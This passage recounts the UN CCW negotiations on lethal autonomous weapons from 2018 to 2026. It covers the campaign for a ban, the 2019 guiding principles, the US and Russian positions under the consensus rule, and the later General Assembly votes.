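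The third argument, which Arkin had put to delegates in 2014, was that autonomy might save lives. The United States submitted a working paper on humanitarian benefits in April 2018. Its delegation had already said that autonomous weapons could guide missiles and bombs more accurately, so that fewer civilians were hit by mistake. Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy told the August session that if autonomy made attacks more humane and lawful, using it would be more ethical than not using it. One example presented to the group was an underwater vessel in development that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it recognised a civilian ship.

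Not all of these examples count against a ban, because better guidance towards a target that a person has chosen is compatible with the campaign's demand. Wareham had told delegates that she was not trying to prohibit every autonomous military system. The argument against a ban is stronger for machines that choose targets themselves, but there was little evidence in that case. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services, warned the same session that otherwise accurate deep learning systems could make glaring errors with great confidence. Wareham thought there were "strong reasons to believe" that machines could never match the human qualities needed to follow the laws of war. Both her view and the claim that the weapons would spare civilians were predictions about future technology.

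Klare attributes American resistance partly to competition with China and Russia, a reason Dorosin did not give. Senior officials in Washington saw leadership in artificial intelligence and robotics as essential to that competition, and a treaty might have slowed military work on both. This would explain why the United States also rejected a political declaration, which would have imposed no legal duties.

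### November 2018: cutting the time

The annual meeting of 21–23 November could still have given the group a stronger mandate. In *Statement on the Way Forward, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham (2018) asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2019 and a sixth protocol "no later than 2020", a year later than her previous target. She told states that if the CCW was really the appropriate forum, "then let's get started". She noted that most states wanted ten days of meetings and that none opposed continuing the talks.

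States renewed the old mandate but gave the group only seven days. In *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed Russia alone for the reduction, and Boulanin and colleagues also say states cut the time at Russia's insistence. At least one delegation, which the August report does not name, had suggested five days, and a document list from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, includes a five-day budget for the talks, dated the day before the meeting opened.

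Cutting meeting time was easier to defend than refusing to talk, because Russia could limit the group's work while supporting its continued existence. Some states also worried about the cost of longer meetings. The consensus rule favoured whoever wanted the fewest days. A government that wanted four weeks could threaten to block a shorter session, but carrying out the threat risked leaving the group with no meeting at all, which Russia could accept more easily than Austria or Brazil.

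Russia also used the rule that week, with some support from China and Cuba, to prevent states from keeping incendiary weapons as a separate item on the next year's agenda. Its conduct may therefore have partly reflected a wider reluctance to let the CCW take on humanitarian questions, as well as its objections to a ban on autonomous weapons.

The meeting ended at 11:55 on Friday night. The group would meet for five days in March 2019 and two in August, with no instruction to negotiate. Wareham said she was dismayed that states had not agreed on a mandate aimed at a treaty, and called for "consideration of another route" to one. Her campaign said seven days was less than the minimum the CCW needed to remain credible. It had described ten days in almost the same words two years earlier.

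## The 2019 guiding principles, the 2021 deadlock and the case for another forum

Although the expert group had only seven formal days in 2019, it agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Ten came from its 2018 report, which had called them "possible" principles. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, recount that the group dropped that qualifier and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. The annual meeting adopted the list in November. In the order and with the letters of the official text, the principles are:

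- (a) The laws of war apply fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law. Its extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
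- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups.
- (g) Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the laws of war.
- (i) Policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technology.
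- (j) Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue, balancing military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

States affirmed the guiding principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the principles created no new legal duties. Some only restate existing duties, such as the duty to review new weapons.

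In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes thought the first principle added nothing, since no state had argued that the laws of war did not apply. He also objected that the principles omitted human rights law, which matters when governments use weapons outside armed conflict. In 2018, Russia and the United States had questioned that law's relevance. He found the new principle on human-machine interaction useful because it tied human involvement to legal compliance, but thought it gave little guidance on what a person must actually do. For example, "operational context" might mean the circumstances of one attack, or merely that a weapon will operate at sea.

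Moyes attributed the principle on upholding compliance mainly to the United States. It looks like a compromise with the Latin American states that had refused any mention of "benefits" in 2018. He accepted that new technology might pose less risk to civilians than existing weapons. But he pointed out that commanders can already comply with the law by calling off an attack, and that the governments promoting this principle do not normally admit to a compliance problem that needs a technical solution.

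He also applied the warning against anthropomorphism to his own side. Some NGOs argued that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, although that rule binds people, not machines. The same criticism applies to Wareham's 2017–2018 argument that machines would never match the human qualities needed to follow the laws of war. A sounder argument would be that commanders cannot meet their own obligations if they do not know what a weapon will attack.

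### Wareham's objections and the French-German alternative

Throughout the year, Wareham opposed accepting the principles as a substitute for a treaty. In her March *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she told delegates that guiding principles, declarations, codes of conduct and collections of military best practice "are not the answer". She said many people were starting to suspect that military powers used the talks to "placate civil society" while investing in weapons with less human control. She added that the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating".

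At an informal consultation in June, she declined to discuss most of the six-page draft by the chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. Her *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gave as the reason that governments could use weak measures to justify continued investment in the weapons. This implied that such measures might be harmful as well as inadequate. As evidence of growing military interest, she cited Russian, Australian and American working papers on the uses or advantages of autonomy. The papers do show interest, but they don't show that the guiding principles encouraged it. The United States wrote its paper for the April 2018 session, months before the group agreed its first draft of the principles.

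Wareham thought only one line of the draft mattered, which proposed two more years of work towards a "framework". She asked why it did not mention a legally binding instrument. In August, in another *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she called the proposed measures "inadequate and insufficient" and complained that delegates were gradually replacing "human control" with weaker terms such as "human judgment" and "human element". At the formal session a few days later, in her *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, she welcomed the extra meeting time proposed for the next two years and a new reference to human control in the latest draft. But she said the phrase "normative and operational frameworks" was so vague that states could accept it without deciding what they were working towards.

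The final report confirmed her complaint about language. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, although most states used it and Brazil and Costa Rica objected to the removal. The United States and Australia argued that "control" could mean different, even contradictory, things. The report used "human-machine interaction" as its general term and referred to "elements of control and judgement".

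France and Germany wanted to put the group's findings into practice through a political declaration based on the principles, which might later lead to a code of conduct. Governments that could not get a treaty past the consensus rule could at least make a political commitment without Russia's or America's agreement. On 26 September, foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed such a declaration at the UN General Assembly, under a French and German initiative called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Wareham noted that this was the largest group of senior representatives to have acknowledged the problem.

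The declaration added little. It asked states to keep future weapons "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control", and attached the eleven principles unchanged. State control is a much looser standard than human control over each attack, since a government can control a weapon by deciding when to buy and deploy it. Article 36 concluded that the new label let France and Germany claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised. It also pointed out that the principles are described in their own text as guidance for further work, and so could hardly be its final product.

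Wareham made a similar point in November, in her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* to the annual meeting. She asked what was next "with the political declaration behind us" and described further guiding principles as "diplomatic treading water". She urged states to negotiate "here at the CCW or elsewhere". By then her list of states calling for a ban had reached 30, including China, whose position was narrower. In her report on the meeting, she put the number of states opposed to new law at about a dozen but named only eight, including France.

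### What Russia obtained in 2019

Russia's objections affected both the debate and the timetable. Late one night in August, its delegation repeatedly asserted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, since many existing weapons already had it. This frustrated other delegations, which had broadly agreed to focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. Russia's point had some merit, since missile-defence systems already have autonomy, but it was a reason to work out which kinds of autonomy were acceptable rather than to drop the subject.

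In November the chair and many states wanted the group's mandate to cover the "development" of a framework as well as its clarification and consideration. Russia objected that only the 2021 Review Conference could change the mandate, but eventually accepted the word. It held out longer over meeting time, asking for twenty days over the next two years and citing the CCW's poor finances, while almost every other state wanted thirty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, leaving the exact number for a later meeting.

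Wareham blamed "a handful of military powers", above all Russia and the United States, for preventing a more focused mandate. That is broadly fair for 2019. The United States removed the campaign's preferred term from the report, Russia alone resisted the longer timetable, and both opposed even new political measures. But there was no agreed alternative. Some governments wanted a treaty, others a declaration, and others better national weapons reviews. Portugal proposed a compilation of existing law modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which sets out how the law applies to private military companies.

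### Is existing law sufficient?

The annual meeting had scheduled the 2020 sessions for June and August, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the group did not meet until 21–25 September. In her *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* on the fourth day, Wareham (2020) said the choice before states came down to whether existing international law was sufficient to deal with "all the serious concerns raised by removing human control". She said that states still had many doubts about this after more than seven years of talks, and that a new treaty was therefore "the only logical outcome".

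Whether existing law is adequate depends on what it is supposed to achieve. The United States and Russia judged it by whether it protected civilians and regulated attacks. They could therefore argue that an autonomous weapon is lawful if it distinguishes civilians from combatants and its users follow the rules, and unlawful otherwise. Wareham also regarded the loss of human control as a harm in itself. No general rule in the laws of war expressly requires a person to approve each target, so existing law fails her test almost by definition. A government could accept everything she said about legal gaps and still reject a treaty because it did not consider the loss of human control harmful in itself.

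Doubts about existing law do not necessarily justify a new treaty. If states interpret the rules differently, a compilation like the one Portugal proposed might help. Wareham rejected such compilations, along with promises of transparency and best practices in weapons reviews, and called them "premature". Her case for a treaty is stronger where states agree on what the law requires but want it to require more. Austria, Brazil and Mexico took that position in 2019, when they argued that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force.

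Her Human Rights Watch colleague Bonnie Docherty was more positive about the principles. States had submitted national commentaries on them, and the previous chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, had identified their common points. In her *Statement on Commonalities*, Docherty said the exercise had led to more substantive discussions. She estimated that at least three-quarters of states treated human control as central. She sorted the measures they mentioned into three types. Some give the operator enough information to make a decision, others are built into the weapon, such as a way to intervene after activation, and the rest limit where, when and against what it may operate. She wanted a treaty to combine a general duty of human control with prohibitions on weapons that target people or are beyond human control because of machine learning. Her proposal was more precise than a call to ban "killer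 robots" and would have allowed some autonomous systems under restrictions.

Despite the agreement she described, the group closed its 2020 work in April 2021 without a substantive text that all states accepted, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch. The chair instead issued a summary, which suggested that states might agree to require a human operator or commander to exercise "judgement", the American term, over the operational context. It listed much the same options for next steps as in 2018.

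### The missed deadline of 2021

The group met three times in 2021, in August, late September and December. The dates given by Digital Watch add up to twenty working days, the most the 2019 decision allowed, compared with seven in 2019. Delegations again presented options ranging from a treaty to no new measures, and could not reach consensus even on how to record their discussions. The chair's summary went into an annex. Digital Watch does not name the states that objected, so it does not establish that Russia alone was responsible for the failure. The outcome weakens the campaign's earlier complaint that the talks lacked time, since the positions were no closer after twenty days than after seven.

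The Review Conference opened the following week, with the French disarmament ambassador, Yann Hwang, as president. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to agree on a plan to restrict certain types of autonomous weapon. That March, a UN panel had reported that the first autonomous drone attack might already have taken place in Libya. Gadgets 360, a technology news site, reported from the opening that diplomats thought a decision to launch a treaty was unlikely and expected Russia, among others, to oppose one. One diplomat involved in the talks said there was "not enough support" for launching one. States agreed only to continue the expert group in 2022.

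Wareham had handed over leadership of the coalition in March and no longer spoke for it. Clare Conboy commented publicly for the coalition at the opening, saying that technology was starting to outpace diplomacy and calling the conference a historic opportunity. The CCW failed by the standard Wareham had set in September 2020, when she was still coordinator. She had said that if states could not launch negotiations by the Review Conference, "it will be time to find another forum".

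### The case for a treaty made elsewhere

The argument for leaving the CCW is that other forums do not give every opponent a veto. A majority can adopt a resolution in the General Assembly, and willing states can write their own rules of procedure in a separate conference, as they did for the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Wareham told the CCW in August 2019 that her campaign was "looking closely" at the Assembly and other routes. The guiding principle that calls the CCW an "appropriate framework" did not prevent states from going elsewhere. It was not binding, and Article 36 observed that it called the CCW an appropriate forum, not the appropriate one.

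A treaty made this way might not include the countries best able to build the weapons. The first General Assembly committee vote on the subject, in 2023, suggests which ones might stay out. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records 164 votes in favour. Although the resolution did not ban anything, Russia and India were among the five states that voted against it, and China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among the eight that abstained. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin raised a more practical difficulty in their account of 2019. A separate process needs a government to lead it and pay for it, and none of the advanced military powers that wanted progress in the CCW had shown clear interest in starting one.

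Wareham replied that a treaty can affect countries that never sign it. She argued that clear rules would "help stigmatize problematic weapons technology" and so influence outside states and armed groups as well as members. The comparison with landmines is limited, however, because a practice is harder to stigmatise when nobody can prove it happened. An inspector can identify a mine on the ground, but a drone that selected its own target may look exactly like one with a remote pilot.

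Keeping the talks in Geneva does not guarantee that the military powers will join a treaty either, since states can decline to join a CCW protocol. It gives those powers a say in the text, which may make them more likely to accept it, but it also lets them stop other states from adopting one. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on how likely they are to join eventually, and by 2021 neither Russia nor the United States had given much sign that it would.

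### After 2021

The General Assembly took up the issue, but more as a source of pressure on the CCW than as a replacement for it. In November 2024, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved talks in New York that would include all states, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign was later named. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) cited the result as evidence that states urgently needed to open negotiations on a ban, though the resolution itself created only a forum for discussion.

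A year later the committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. The full Assembly passed that text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the October 2026 committee vote, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and support had hardly changed since 2023. The majority could have started treaty talks in New York but had sent the work back to Geneva.

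From 2024 the expert group made some progress, working on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A draft from that November would have prohibited the use of LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This restored the reference to human control that the United States had removed in 2019, alongside the American reference to human judgement. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That removed at least part of the old objection that nobody knew what a treaty would cover.

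Before the Review Conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge's 2026 Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the cancellation of some formal meetings.

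*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol" in favour of an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. The conference president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, confirmed the change of verb to AFP but attributed the objection only to "some countries" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, AFP, 2026).

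States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, a step beyond discussing its elements, but left open whether it would be legally binding. That was the supporters' main concession, and Wareham had raised the same point in June 2019, when she asked whether a "normative instrument" would bind anyone. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she allowed that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

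Wareham was right that the consensus rule would keep a negotiating mandate out of reach, but less accurate about how governments would respond. She had warned the CCW that it would be "impossible to contain this issue" there for another two years without action, and that states keen on a treaty would take another path. Seven years later, the governments most committed to a treaty were still proposing it in the CCW. After the November result, Løvold wrote that they would now have to pursue it elsewhere, while Farge reported observers and former military officials saying only that states should be ready to consider another forum.
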